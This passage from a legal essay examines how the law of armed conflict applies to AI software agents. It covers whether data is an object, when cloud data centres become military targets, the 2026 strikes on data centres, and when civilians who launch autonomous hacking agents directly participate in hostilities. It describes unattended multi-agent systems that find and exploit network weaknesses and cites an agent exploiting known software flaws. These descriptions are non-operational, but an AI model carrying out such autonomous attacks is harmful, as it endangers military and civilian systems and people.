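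The method of attack also matters. Deleting a copy through the network may harm no civilians, so even a small advantage can justify it. Bombing a shared building to remove one copy out of twenty would be much harder to justify.

### Is data an object?

An agent is a thing and not a person, but that does not settle whether it is an "object" under Article 52. An agent consists of files, and lawyers have argued for more than a decade over whether the word "object" covers anything intangible. The Protocol does not resolve the question, because it defines civilian objects only as all objects that are not military objectives.

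Most of the Tallinn experts thought that data is not an object under current law. They relied on the ordinary meaning of "object" and on the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which describes an object as something visible and tangible. They accepted that an operation against data can still be an attack if it damages equipment or stops it from working. A minority argued that the majority's view would leave essential civilian records, such as tax, bank and social security data, open to deletion. They thought the severity of the consequences should decide whether particular data counts as an object.

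States have since disagreed about whether data is an object. Denmark's military manual says that data is generally not an object, and an Israeli deputy attorney general, Roy Schöndorf, said in 2020 that only tangible things can be objects. France said in 2019 that the principle of distinction protects content data such as bank and medical records. Romania, Norway and Costa Rica also extend the rules on targeting to data, and Germany has said that stocks of data can become military objectives, which implies that they are objects. These are too few states to establish a customary rule that binds all states.

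The dispute over whether data is an object has practical consequences in Ukraine. Russian attackers have used more than fifteen types of wiper (malware that destroys data and systems) there, according to the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* article on cyber war crimes. If data is an object, deliberately wiping a civilian archive is an attack on a civilian object. The Tallinn majority would treat it as an attack only if the deletion also caused damage or a loss of function.

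Whether code is an object makes almost no difference for the fuel-base agent. If code is not an object, Article 52 does not restrict its deletion, and if it is, the agent is a military objective. The question matters much more for harmless programs, such as an agent that a travel company uses to book hotels. The enemy is forbidden to attack that agent if its code is an object, but otherwise may be free to delete it, at least if the company's computers keep working. Some scholars would treat program code as an object but not stored content, which would protect the booking agent but perhaps not its customer records. The hospital's scheduling agent is safer on any of these views, because medical facilities have special protection that does not depend on the meaning of "object".

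The dispute also affects physical attacks. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* that customers had permanently lost data. An attacker who accepts the Tallinn majority's view would count the ruined servers as civilian damage, but not the lost files themselves.

### Shared clouds

An army is more likely to use a commercial cloud, which spreads the work of many customers over many machines, than to rent a single server. In *Vilken server får jag bekämpa?* ("Which server may I attack?"), Sävland (2026), a Swedish army captain, imagines a brigade that has found the digital service through which the enemy's commanders receive sensor data. The service runs in a commercial cloud that also carries civilian services, and its computations can move from one physical server to another. The brigade therefore has to decide whether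 its target is one server, several, or the whole data centre.

The law has no intermediate category for such "dual-use" objects. If the armed forces' use of an object makes it a military objective, it stops being a civilian object, even if most of its users are civilians. The Lieber Institute article accepts this but calls for separate assessments of a data centre's building and support systems, its servers and network equipment, and its data and applications. The Just Security analysis treats the building and the networked servers inside it as a single military objective.

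States disagree about whether damage to the civilian parts of a target counts in the proportionality assessment. The United States and Israel hold that if an attacker cannot hit one part of an object without damaging the rest, the whole object is the target and damage to its civilian parts does not count. The ICRC holds that it does. Suppose the fuel-base agent runs on four of a data centre's ten thousand servers. On the US and Israeli view, an enemy who bombs the building need not count damage to the other 9,996 servers, whereas on the ICRC's view the enemy must count it and take feasible precautions to spare them.

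The ICRC's approach seems better suited to cloud computing, because a data centre may have thousands of customers who cannot know who shares their building. Even an apartment block with one military tenant is a difficult case. Under the US and Israeli approach, the attacker must still count injuries to staff and damage to neighbouring buildings, and must consider a less harmful method if one would achieve the same result. If the defenders can get into the officer's cloud account and shut the agent down, that may be a feasible alternative to a bomb.

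Both approaches also count indirect harm, but not mere inconvenience. An attacker who can foresee that hospitals will lose services their patients need must include the resulting deaths and injuries. According to the Just Security analysis, people in Dubai who could not reach their bank accounts would matter only if this led to physical consequences, such as severe hunger. It remains unsettled whether a loss of function without physical damage counts. Attackers have to assess only the effects they can foresee, and a cloud company's security makes it hard for outsiders to learn which services depend on a particular building.

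The state that uses the cloud must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks, for example by keeping military systems apart from civilian ones. South Korea built a separate data centre for its defence ministry, and Amazon sells the US Department of Defense self-contained units that can operate outside its ordinary sites. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) points out that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risk to civilians in war. SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, argues that data centres should not be lawful targets at all, and calls for a firewall between military and civilian use. Current law contains no such exemption, though this is a reasonable argument for new rules.

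### Future use and doubt

A broad reading of the word "purpose" could expose far more data centres to attack. The Lieber Institute article argues that a contract for military use can be enough to show what the enemy intends, and that servers with unusual computing power may qualify as military objectives even before any army uses them. The Just Security analysis rejects reliance on contracts between a cloud company and an army, and requires that the particular centre be in military use or almost certain to be in the future.

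The stricter reading is more convincing. Language-model agents can run in almost any large data centre with suitable chips, so if capability were enough, a belligerent could treat most of the enemy's AI industry as a target. *Dual-Purpose Objects* itself warns against presuming that such infrastructure is targetable, and accepts that a powerful computer may not qualify if the enemy has several alternatives.

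Article 52 also requires an attacker to presume, in case of doubt, that an object that normally serves civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not contributing effectively to military action. The US manual similarly requires commanders to treat objects as protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The Tallinn experts disagreed about whether the presumption is customary law, and their rule requires only a careful assessment before anyone concludes that a civilian object has a military use.

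The answer depends heavily on how much doubt about a target should rule out an attack. The Just Security analysis describes doubt as a continuum and lists what an attacker should consider: the value of the intended effect, the chance of achieving it, the degree of uncertainty, and the harm to civilians if the identification is wrong. The fuel base's defenders might trace the agent to a cloud address and know only that it was there an hour ago. That could justify cutting off traffic from the address, which they can undo, but it would hardly justify firing a missile at the building that houses the servers.

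### The strikes of 2026

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was also damaged, possibly by a drone that hit something nearby. Some banks in the Emirates reported outages, according to *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Opinio Juris, 2026), and Amazon advised customers to back up critical data and move their operations to unaffected regions. UNIDIR describes the Iranian strikes as the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres. According to SMEX, civil society groups also reported US and Israeli strikes on at least two data centres in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

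Iranian state television said that the Guards had attacked the Amazon centres "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. That aim cannot justify the attack, because an attacker must establish beforehand that a target is a military objective. The US military uses Amazon's cloud, but ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) and the Just Security analysis both found no public evidence that it used these centres. If no army was using the centres or almost certain to use them later, the strikes violated the ban on attacking civilian objects.

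In July, the Guards claimed another attack on Amazon in Bahrain. *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the Guards said they were responding to US strikes on the construction site of a nuclear power plant. The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims* reports that Iran also cited Amazon's support for the US military's use of AI. Only the second reason bears on Article 52, and it would still have to be true of the building that the missiles hit.

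Russia gave reasons that fit the legal test better. In Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026), the ministry says that two centres in Kyiv provided high-speed internet to Ukraine's armed forces. It later described another as an exchange point for military internet traffic, and Sputnik's *Russian Forces Hit Kiev Data Center and Black Sea Supply Routes* (2026) reports its claim that yet another handled military intelligence. Processing intelligence clearly contributes to military action. The contribution of internet access is less clear, since soldiers use it both to direct drones and to call home. These are all the attacker's claims, and even if they are true, they do not show that the civilian harm was proportionate.

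In October, Ukrainian drones hit three of the six Russian data centres of Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine and many other online services. The strikes disrupted payments and deliveries. One of the centres reportedly houses two of Yandex's three supercomputers for training AI models (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*). *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) reports that Kyiv described the strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on similar targets, and also places them in a campaign to weaken Russia's economy.

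Retaliation cannot legally justify the strikes, because Russia and Ukraine are both parties to Additional Protocol I, and Article 52 forbids reprisals against civilian objects. The strikes could still be lawful if the Russian military was using the centres, but Ukraine would have to rely on that use, and the presence of supercomputers does not prove it. Under the Just Security analysis, a centre must be in current military use or planned for it, and having been used to train a model in the past is not enough. In publicly justifying these strikes, no party has mentioned an autonomous software agent running on the machines.

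### Do objects get more protection than soldiers?

Grimal and Pollard claim that under the ICRC's approach, civilian objects will sometimes have more protection than human combatants. This is literally true but not new. An army may shoot an enemy army cook who is on leave in a café but may not target the café, because the law permits armies to fight each other and is meant to spare everything else.

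If an army operates a machine that does what a soldier would do, there is no gap in the law, because military equipment is a military objective by its nature, even when it is switched off. A gap can appear when no party to the conflict uses the machine, as with the care robot that injures soldiers to protect its patient. A software example would be a company's automated security program that traces an army's intrusion and disables the server it came from. The program is defending the company, not helping the other side, so its contribution to military action is doubtful, and doubt counts in favour of civilian status. But the case for changing the law is weaker for software, because the army can disconnect its server and withdraw, whereas soldiers facing the robot may be injured while they hesitate.

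In other respects objects have less protection than people. A munitions factory is a military objective, but the civilians who work there do not lose their protection by making shells. Similarly, a server that processes targeting data may be a lawful target even when the technician who replaces its disks is not. Objects also cannot surrender, and an attacker does not have to weigh the loss of the military objective itself against the military advantage of the attack.

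Grimal and Pollard also reject the ICRC's presumption that people are civilians in cases of doubt, and prefer to judge each case on its facts. Applying this approach to objects would let soldiers respond sooner to a dangerous robot, but it would weaken the protection of commercial clouds, where an attacker can rarely be sure whose programs are running.

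## When does a civilian's cyber operation count as direct participation in hostilities?

A software agent cannot take part in hostilities in the legal sense, because it is an object, but the people who write, supply and launch it can. If they are civilians, the enemy may attack them only while they take a direct part. *Direct Participation in Hostilities in the Age of Cyber* (Wallace, Reeves and Powell, 2021) notes that civilians have contributed to nearly every armed conflict in history, in roles with different degrees of protection. No treaty defines direct participation. *Deconstructing Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Schmitt, 2010) says that lawyers used to judge each case by vague and rather instinctive criteria.

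The ICRC tried to replace this with a general test. It consulted nearly fifty experts between 2003 and 2008, and its legal adviser Nils Melzer then wrote the *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009). The ICRC adopted it as its own view, but the *Guidance* does not bind states, and several of the experts disagreed with important parts of it.

The ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities* sets three requirements. The act must be likely to cause a certain kind of harm (the threshold of harm), there must be a direct causal link between the act and the harm, and the act's purpose must be to support one party to the conflict against another (the belligerent nexus). An act that fails any of these is not direct participation, however much it helps the war effort. The requirements are harder to apply when a software agent chooses its own methods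 than when a person controls every step of an operation.

### Threshold of harm

An act reaches the threshold if it is likely to adversely affect a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people, or destroy objects, that the law protects from direct attack. Military harm does not have to be serious. The ICRC's examples include disrupting the enemy's logistics, clearing its mines and wiretapping its high command. Interfering with military computer networks can be enough, even if the intruder only extracts information. An operation can therefore be direct participation without being violent enough to count as an "attack".

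If a civilian programmer breaks into the fuel base's network by hand and stops the pumps, the act reaches the threshold because the army loses fuel. Crashing a city's bus-ticket website does not reach it, and neither does refusing to help an army. The ICRC accepts that manipulating computer networks or cutting off electricity may seriously affect the public and may be illegal, but it considers that such acts reach the threshold only if they also cause military harm, death, injury or destruction.

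The harm need not occur, as long as it was reasonable to expect it in the circumstances. Schmitt agrees with the ICRC, and points out that it would be absurd to say a civilian who shoots at a soldier and misses has not taken part. The programmer has also taken part if the commands reach the pumps but an engineer restarts them before anyone runs short of fuel.

### Direct causation

Most of the disagreement is about causation. The treaties refer to a "direct" part in hostilities, which implies that people can also take an indirect part and keep their protection. Much of the population contributes to a modern war, for example by growing food or making weapons. The ICRC rejected looser tests, such as whether an act "materially facilitates" harm, because they would expose large parts of the civilian population to attack. It requires that the act bring about the harm "in one causal step". This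 excludes capacity-building, such as scientific research, weapons production, general military training, and supplying an army with money or electricity.

It does not matter whether the act was indispensable to the harm. An army cannot fight without ammunition, but the experts agreed that workers in an ammunition factory do not take a direct part in hostilities. A lookout at an ambush does, even if there are several other lookouts and the ambush would have succeeded without him. An unbroken chain of events from the act to the harm is not enough either. In the ICRC's example of an improvised bomb, someone who plants or detonates it causes the harm directly, but someone who assembles it in a workshop, or buys or smuggles the parts, does not.

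Requiring an act to cause harm in one causal step would be too narrow, because many people share the work in a modern military operation. In a drone strike, one specialist may fly the aircraft by remote control while another controls the missiles. Others mark the target, collect data or transmit orders, and a commander is in charge of them all. Only a few of these people directly cause the harm through their own acts. The ICRC therefore also treats the causal link as direct if an act is an integral part of a "concrete and coordinated tactical operation" that directly causes the harm. Under this integral-part test, everyone in the drone example takes a direct part.

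The same kind of work may or may not count as direct participation, depending on how closely it is tied to a specific operation. A civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front almost certainly takes a direct part, but one who drives it from the factory to a port does not. The truck is a military objective in both cases, but an enemy who attacks it on the way to the port must include the driver's probable death in the proportionality assessment. Training soldiers for a predetermined attack is part of that attack, whereas general training is capacity-building. Similarly, a civilian who maps the fuel base's network for an army team that will stop the pumps that night plays an integral part in the operation, but one who teaches recruits about network security does not.

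A causal link can be direct even when the harm occurs later or far away. The ICRC mentions mines, booby-traps and devices on timers, which act later, and remote-controlled missiles, drones and computer network attacks, which act at a distance. If distance made the link indirect, almost no hacker would ever participate directly in hostilities. A cook who feeds soldiers during a battle is much closer to the fighting but contributes only indirectly. The ICRC's examples also show that nobody can apply "one causal step" literally, since a computer command passes through many machines before it stops a pump, and a mine explodes only when someone steps on it.

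### Belligerent nexus

An act that directly harms an army is direct participation only if its specific purpose is to cause that harm in support of another party to the conflict. Civilians who block a road to delay government troops while insurgents withdraw meet this requirement, but refugees who block the same road as they flee do not, even if they delay the troops just as long. The programmer who stops the pumps to help the other army also meets it, but a criminal who locks the base's computers to extort a ransom for private gain does not, even if this also leaves the army without fuel.

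The ICRC looks at the purpose of the act, not the person's state of mind. Civilians forced to fight can therefore lose their protection, as can children. The test is whether the act can reasonably be perceived as designed to support one side by harming the other. People who have no idea of the role they are playing are an exception and keep their protection, such as a driver who does not know that the vehicle contains a remote-controlled bomb. The same exception covers the dentist whose computer an intruder secretly takes over, so the enemy may not attack the dentist, whatever the status of the computer.

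Self-defence against unlawful violence also lacks a belligerent nexus. If civilians lost their protection by resisting soldiers who had come to murder or loot, their resistance would make an unlawful attack lawful.

### When participation begins and ends

Direct participation includes preparing for a specific hostile act, travelling to the place where it happens and returning. Loading bombs onto an aircraft for an attack counts, even if the aircraft leaves the next day and the crew choose the target only during the flight, but moving bombs from a factory to a storehouse for unspecified later use does not. If a hacker does not need to travel, the ICRC limits participation to carrying out the act and the preparation integral to it. If the programmer starts preparing the intrusion at nine, stops the pumps at eleven and then goes to lunch, the enemy may not attack during lunch.

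A civilian can therefore lose and regain protection many times, which lawyers call the "revolving door". Between hostile acts, the other side may use force only under the stricter standards of law enforcement or self-defence. The revolving door does not apply to members of an organised armed group who have a continuous combat function.

The ICRC also holds that an attacker may not use more force than is actually necessary, even against people who have lost their protection. Its experts disagreed strongly about this. Some thought killing is lawful only if capture is impossible, while others denied any duty to capture. But none claimed that soldiers may kill someone when there is plainly no military need.

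### Schmitt, Boothby and the Israeli Supreme Court

Schmitt took part in the ICRC's expert meetings and became one of the main critics of the resulting guidance. His *Deconstructing Direct Participation in Hostilities* examines the three requirements. *The Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities: A Critical Analysis*, also by Schmitt, argues that the ICRC repeatedly gave too much weight to humanity and that states would therefore be sceptical. *And for Such Time As* (2010), by Bill Boothby, then a Royal Air Force lawyer writing in a personal capacity, criticises how the ICRC dates the beginning and end of participation.

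Schmitt often refers to the Israeli Supreme Court's December 2006 judgment in the Targeted Killings case. An Israeli human rights group, the Public Committee Against Torture, had challenged the government's policy of killing suspected militants. Melzer reports that the court held that members of independent Palestinian armed groups were civilians under the law of international armed conflict. The court therefore had to decide when such people take a direct part in hostilities and for how long. The judgment is not binding outside Israel, but both the ICRC and its critics cite it.

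Schmitt objects that the threshold of harm covers only acts that hurt the enemy or protected people and objects. He would also include acts that strengthen a civilian's own side, such as repairing a runway at a forward airfield. A gain for one side in war is usually a loss for the other, and the repair is much easier to link to the gain than to any particular harm.

The ICRC sets this limit because the general war effort consists largely of activities that maintain or build up a party's capacity. Schmitt accepts that most of these activities should not count as direct participation, but thinks the causation requirement can exclude them. The two positions are therefore fairly close. The ICRC excludes the repair of airports only "outside the context of concrete military operations", so it could probably treat the repair of Schmitt's runway as an integral part of an operation if aircraft were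 waiting to take off on a particular mission. The difference matters more for a civilian who maintains an army's network defences every day, but not for any particular operation.

Schmitt argues that the ICRC gives no legal basis for its "one causal step" standard and that the standard cannot be taken literally. Collecting tactical intelligence on the battlefield is undeniably direct participation, even though others may have to combine the information, analyse it and send it to the troops before it has any effect. He would use only the integral-part test and apply it to people who act alone as well as to coordinated operations.

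The ICRC's integral-part test covers intelligence for attacking forces, so the intelligence example is not a decisive objection. But the example suggests that this test decides most cases. The main disagreement is about bomb-making. Schmitt writes that few states would hesitate to attack people who are assembling improvised bombs, since it may be the only chance to stop them before they plant the bombs in secret. He reports that nearly all the experts who had military experience or worked for governments involved in combat agreed. Boothby would count assembling a bomb for a particular mission as direct participation, but not assembling bombs for unspecified future attacks. He also argues that preparation can count even if the enemy cannot recognise it, because the answer depends on the character of the act.

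The ICRC answers that "direct" would lose its meaning if civilians forfeited protection through acts too remote from the fighting. It also acknowledges that its experts disagreed about whether making improvised bombs or missiles can be more than capacity-building. The Israeli court, which did not have to choose between these tests, held that ordering a hostile act and driving ammunition to where fighters will use it are both direct participation. The ICRC reaches the same results through the integral-part test.

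The court disagreed with the later Guidance more clearly on voluntary human shields (civilians who go to a military target to deter an attack). It held that they take a direct part if they act freely and out of support for a terrorist organisation. Schmitt agrees, because enough volunteers could make any attack on the target disproportionate. The ICRC says that shields who physically obstruct troops may take a direct part, but those who only make an air strike legally harder do not. It argues that attackers see these shields as a legal obstacle because they are still protected. Just Security notes that Melzer defended this position in a published reply to Schmitt. Schmitt reads the ICRC as requiring a physical act, a requirement he thinks is out of touch with modern warfare. If the ICRC does require a physical act, the requirement cannot be strict, because the ICRC accepts that computer network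 attacks cause harm directly.

Boothby argues that customary law contains no "revolving door", through which a civilian loses protection from attack while fighting and regains it between fights. Under the Guidance, a civilian who fights regularly without joining an armed group is better protected than a soldier, whom the enemy may attack at any time. Boothby thinks that someone who cleans and hides a weapon after each fight, ready for the next, is still taking part. He finds an early version of this idea in the Lieber Code, the Union army's 1863 instructions for the American Civil War, which denied prisoner-of-war rights to men who went home to peaceful life between fights.

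The Israeli court rejected the government's claim that the words "for such time" were not customary law. But it interpreted them broadly for a civilian who has joined a terrorist organisation and commits "a chain of hostilities, with short periods of rest between them". Such a person loses protection for the whole chain, because the court regarded the periods of rest as preparation for the next act.

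The ICRC calls the revolving door "an integral part, not a malfunction" of the law. Soldiers usually cannot know whether a civilian who is not fighting now has fought repeatedly before and intends to do so again, and if they act on guesses they will kill the wrong people. The ICRC thinks armies must accept the disadvantage as long as civilians participate only sporadically and without organisation. It would often reach the same result as the court on different grounds, since a person who commits a chain of hostile acts for an armed group that belongs to a party to the conflict probably has a continuous combat function. The ICRC and the court differ most clearly over people who act repeatedly but alone, as many hackers do.

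If it is unclear whether a person's conduct amounts to direct participation, the ICRC presumes that the person is protected. It reasons that civilian protection is the general rule, which applies unless the exception is shown to apply. Soldiers must be as certain as they can reasonably be, given the intelligence available, the urgency, and the harm a mistake would cause, but they do not need the certainty required in a criminal court.

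Schmitt replies that this presumption has no basis in law. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I covers doubt about whether a person is a civilian, not doubt about what a known civilian is doing. He had earlier argued that lawyers should interpret grey areas "in favor of finding direct participation", partly because this gives civilians a reason to stay away from the fighting. The Israeli court cited that passage but also required careful verification before an attack in cases of doubt. Schmitt is right about the wording of Article 50, but his incentive argument is weaker, since someone who has done nothing hostile cannot avoid a mistaken attack by changing their behaviour. The two kinds of doubt are also hard to separate in cyber operations, where defenders may not know who an intruder is or exactly what they have done.

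### The Tallinn Manual on cyber operations

The manual's rule on direct participation, now Rule 97, repeats the treaty rule almost word for word. Melzer and Boothby both worked on the first edition with Schmitt, so the same disagreements unsurprisingly came up again.

According to the commentary in Schmitt's first edition, the experts generally accepted the ICRC's three requirements. But they described the threshold of harm in terms of the act's "intended or actual effect", whereas the ICRC considers what harm is objectively likely. A hopeless attempt to break into a military network could therefore meet the Tallinn threshold but not the ICRC's. Some of the experts also accepted the argument about benefit, and gave the example of maintaining passive defences for military computer systems.

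| What the civilian does | Did the experts count it as direct participation? |
| --- | --- |
| Carries out a cyber attack related to the conflict | Yes |
| Floods enemy military systems with traffic to make them unusable | Yes |
| Looks for weaknesses in a target system to make a specific attack possible | Yes |
| Writes malware to exploit particular weaknesses in a target | Yes |
| Gathers information on enemy operations through networks and passes it to the armed forces | Yes |
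| Writes malware and makes it openly available online | No, even if someone uses it in the conflict |
| Maintains computer equipment in general | No, even if someone later uses it in hostilities |
| Steals enemy funds for private gain | No |
| Steals funds to pay for particular military operations | Some said yes |
| Supplies malware to people who will clearly use it in attacks, without knowing the target | They disagreed |

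As the table shows, whether an act counts as direct participation depends heavily on its link to a specific attack. Writing malware resembles assembling a bomb, which the ICRC treats as indirect participation. The Tallinn experts, however, counted writing malware as direct participation if the programmer wrote it to exploit particular weaknesses in a target. The ICRC could agree if the work was an integral part of a specific operation. Otherwise it would presumably class the programmer with weapons designers. The Tallinn experts could not agree whether supplying malware without knowing the target has a direct enough causal link to the later attack.

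The experts who counted theft to finance military operations as direct participation went further than the ICRC, which regards both financing a party and depriving its enemy of money as indirect participation. The experts' view is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the act cause harm in one causal step, since somebody still has to spend the money on an operation and carry it out.

All the experts agreed that participation includes what a person does immediately before and after the hostile act, such as travelling to and from the computer. Some extended it to any earlier or later stage causally linked to the act. On that view, participation could begin when a hacker first probes the target for weaknesses and last until the hacker has assessed the damage and decided whether to attack again.

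It was harder to determine when participation starts and ends if the malware acts after a delay. The commentary uses the example of a logic bomb, malicious code that waits in a system until something triggers it. The trigger may be a date, a command, or something the target itself does, such as switching on the radar that guides an anti-aircraft missile. Most of the experts thought that a person's participation lasts from when they become involved in planning until they end their active role.

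Suppose a civilian starts planning on 1 March, plants a logic bomb in the fuel base's network on 10 March and sends the command that activates it on 30 March. The majority view is that the enemy may attack this person at any time during those thirty days. A minority would treat planting and activation as two separate acts, and the person would be protected from attack between them. If a colleague sends the command instead, the first person's participation may end on 10 March, before any damage occurs.

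Under the majority's approach, if a civilian plants a logic bomb on a timer and has nothing more to do, their active role ends on 10 March, even though the pumps will not stop until 30 March. The defenders may first learn of the operation after the civilian has regained protection. This odd result arises because civilians lose protection only while they participate, not as punishment afterwards.

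The experts disagreed about repeated operations along the same lines as Boothby and the ICRC. In the commentary's example, an activist hacker carries out seven cyber attacks on the enemy's command system in a month. Some experts thought that the enemy could attack the hacker only during each of the seven operations. Others thought that the hacker was a lawful target for the whole month, and beyond it unless there was a clear sign that the attacks had stopped. A cyber attack may take only minutes, so on the first view the enemy could rarely find the hacker in time. On the second view, the enemy could lawfully kill a hacker who had stopped weeks earlier without announcing it.

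The experts also disagreed about what an attacker must do when it is unclear whether a civilian is participating directly in hostilities. Some accepted a presumption against direct participation. Others said only that the attacker must review all the relevant information and act reasonably in the circumstances.

### What states have said

Most published national positions on cyber operations contain little about direct participation. Germany's 2021 position is one of the more detailed. In it, Germany adopts the ICRC's three requirements and says, in the ICRC's words, that interfering with military computer networks or transmitting targeting information for an attack could be enough. France gave its own examples in 2019, including installing malicious code, preparing a network of hijacked computers for an attack, and developing software specifically for a hostile act. The last is close to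 the Tallinn experts' view of malware written for a particular target.

The United States does not accept that the Guidance accurately states customary law. *Totality of the Circumstances* (2017), an article by a US Marine Corps lawyer, contrasts the Guidance with the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, which lists factors to weigh in each case. The manual counts acts that effectively and substantially contribute to an enemy's ability to conduct or sustain combat operations as direct participation, which is closer to Schmitt's position on benefit than to the ICRC's. It also rejects the revolving door. American forces could therefore lawfully target a civilian hacker on a day when German forces, if they also followed the Guidance on timing, could not.

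Brazil has asked for clarification of when a civilian acting in cyberspace takes a direct part in hostilities. In its 2021 contribution to the UN discussions on cyberspace, it listed this question among the points on which states might develop further norms.

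## Does launching an agent that makes its own choices count as direct participation?

Suppose a civilian volunteer launches the fuel-base agent at nine on Monday morning, closes the laptop and goes to work. The agent spends the day exploring the base's network. On Tuesday evening it stops the pumps by a route the volunteer has never heard of. If the launch was direct participation in hostilities, the enemy could lawfully have attacked the volunteer at nine on Monday, and perhaps for some time afterwards. If it was not, the volunteer never lost protection from attack, although the enemy could still disable the agent and prosecute the volunteer if captured.

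The requirements of threshold of harm and belligerent nexus are easily met here. Stopping the pumps hurts an army's operations, and the volunteer launched the agent to help the other side. Causation is harder to establish because the volunteer did nothing between Monday morning and Tuesday evening, while the software chose every step.

Saito, Godsoe and Phan argue in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that, on the ICRC's reading of the law, a civilian who launches an agent that makes its own choices has not taken a direct part in hostilities. They think this result conflicts with the purpose of the rule and shows where the doctrine needs updating.

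### Three civilian hackers

Saito and colleagues compare three civilians, each of whom leaves more of the work to AI than the last. One is a volunteer in the IT Army of Ukraine, which coordinates civilian hackers through the messaging service Telegram. The volunteer asks a language model to draft a script that floods Russian military systems with traffic, edits the draft and runs it from a home computer. This is direct participation because a person chooses the target and starts the attack, and the model only helps to write the code.

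Another hacker uses an agent that looks for weaknesses in a target and proposes ways to exploit them, but takes each step only after the hacker approves it. Saito and colleagues base this case on a 2024 experiment by Richard Fang and others, in which an agent built on GPT-4 in 91 lines of code exploited 87% of a set of known software flaws when given their public descriptions. Such an agent may propose steps that the hacker would never have thought of, but the hacker still makes the decisions, and the operation lasts only as long as the hacker pays attention, so this is direct participation too.

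The third hacker sets up a team of agents, one of which plans the work and assigns parts of it to specialised agents. The hacker tells the team to find and exploit weaknesses in the network of a Russian military logistics provider, sets some operating parameters, launches the system and leaves. Over the following hours or days, the system explores the network, plans an attack, writes the code, runs it and adapts to the defences. Saito and colleagues knew of no documented case of civilian hackers using such a system in the war in Ukraine, but thought the technical barrier was low. The hacker who leaves the system to run unattended is in almost the same position as the volunteer who attacks the fuel base.

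### Why the causal link may fail

The ICRC requires that an act bring about the harm in one causal step. Many steps separate the launch of the unattended hacker from the harm, and none is a human act. But a computer worm also goes through many steps, and Saito and colleagues accept that a person who releases one causes the harm directly. Their argument is about who makes the operative decisions, meaning those about what harm to cause and how.

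Someone who lays a mine has already decided that it will explode when a person steps on it, and someone who writes a worm has already decided how it will spread and what it will do when it arrives. Neither knows who will step on the mine or which machines the worm will reach, but the mine and the worm only carry out those decisions. An agent given only a goal makes the operative decisions itself, after the person has left, using information it gathers along the way.

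Saito and colleagues describe this as a difference between people inside and outside the system that generates the decisions. On their account, a person who pulls a trigger, lays a mine or helps to fly an armed drone is inside it. A person who finances an army or assembles parts of a bomb is outside it, because somebody else will decide how to use the money or parts. Saito and colleagues argue that the ICRC's examples follow the same pattern, although the ICRC does not use this distinction. A hacker who leaves an agent running unattended fits neither group, because the hacker has left the decisions open but has not passed them to another person.

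The ICRC's alternative is the integral-part test, and Saito and colleagues give two reasons why the hacker also fails it. First, the test was designed for several people who share the work, like the crew behind a drone strike, but the hacker acts alone. The system does not count as another participant because the ICRC's categories apply to human beings. Second, the operation is not concrete enough at launch. A drone strike has a target, a time and assigned roles before anyone contributes to it, whereas the hacker's operation takes shape only as the system runs.

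If neither test applies, the launch is indirect participation, like capacity-building, and the hacker keeps a civilian's full protection. Saito and colleagues think this result is correct under the doctrine as stated but conflicts with its aim, because the hacker has deliberately sent a hostile system against a military target. They also concede that, unlike people who do capacity-building, the hacker sets up a specific operation, and that this difference is important.

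### How much the person fixes at launch

Saito and colleagues propose a five-level scale for their second reason, the lack of a concrete operation. The level depends on how much the person decides when launching the system and how much they leave open. The examples in the table are about watering plants.

| Level | What the person fixes | What the system chooses | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
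| 1 | Target, method and every step | Nothing | "Open valve 3 at six o'clock for ten minutes to water the tomato bed" |
| 2 | Target and kind of method | The exact technique | "Water the tomato bed with the drip pipes" |
| 3 | Target | The method | "Make sure the tomato bed gets enough water" |
| 4 | A scope or class of targets | Targets within the scope, and methods | "Keep my vegetable garden watered" |
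| 5 | An objective | Targets, methods and execution | "Get the village's gardens through the drought" |

The level depends on the instruction, so the same agent can run at Level 1 today and Level 5 tomorrow. Approving steps while the agent runs does not change the level. According to Saito and colleagues, the ICRC's tests apply without difficulty at Levels 1 and 2. The answer is more contested at Levels 3 and 4, but lawyers can still reach one with existing concepts. Only Level 5 operations lack the content that the integral-part test needs.

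The fuel-base instruction is at Level 4. It specifies one base and one result, and the agent chooses which machines to attack and how. The article's example of Level 4 is an instruction to disrupt fuel distribution at a single military installation.

Saito and colleagues place their unattended hacker at Level 5 because, they say, the hacker states only an objective and the system generates the targets. But in their description of the case, the hacker names a particular logistics provider, and elsewhere in the article they say that the launch fixes the target organisation. An organisation is a scope within which the system picks machines, so by their definitions the case belongs at Level 4. They could answer that a logistics provider may have many sites, like the military logistics network in their Level 5 example, where the system chooses among installations. But a network is also a scope,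 as is the village in the table, and the line between the two levels is hard to find. If the case is at Level 4, the operation may have been concrete enough after all.

The remaining obstacle is the absence of other people, which Saito and colleagues treat as a separate problem that their scale cannot remove. Yet they also say that either of the ICRC's tests works at Levels 1 and 2, even though a hacker working alone can give a Level 1 instruction. If a lone hacker can never satisfy the integral-part test, that must be true at every level. Failing that test would matter little at Level 1, where the launch satisfies the requirement of one causal step. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether decisions that the system makes after launch break the causal link.

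The scale may be more useful to a court after the event than to an army during it. Saito and colleagues suggest that companies that host agents should record the level of each launch. They admit that hackers who run agents on their own computers would leave no such record, and that others could disguise a Level 5 goal by splitting it across several instructions. The fuel base's defenders can see what the agent does in their network, but not what the volunteer typed.

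### The agent as a weapon

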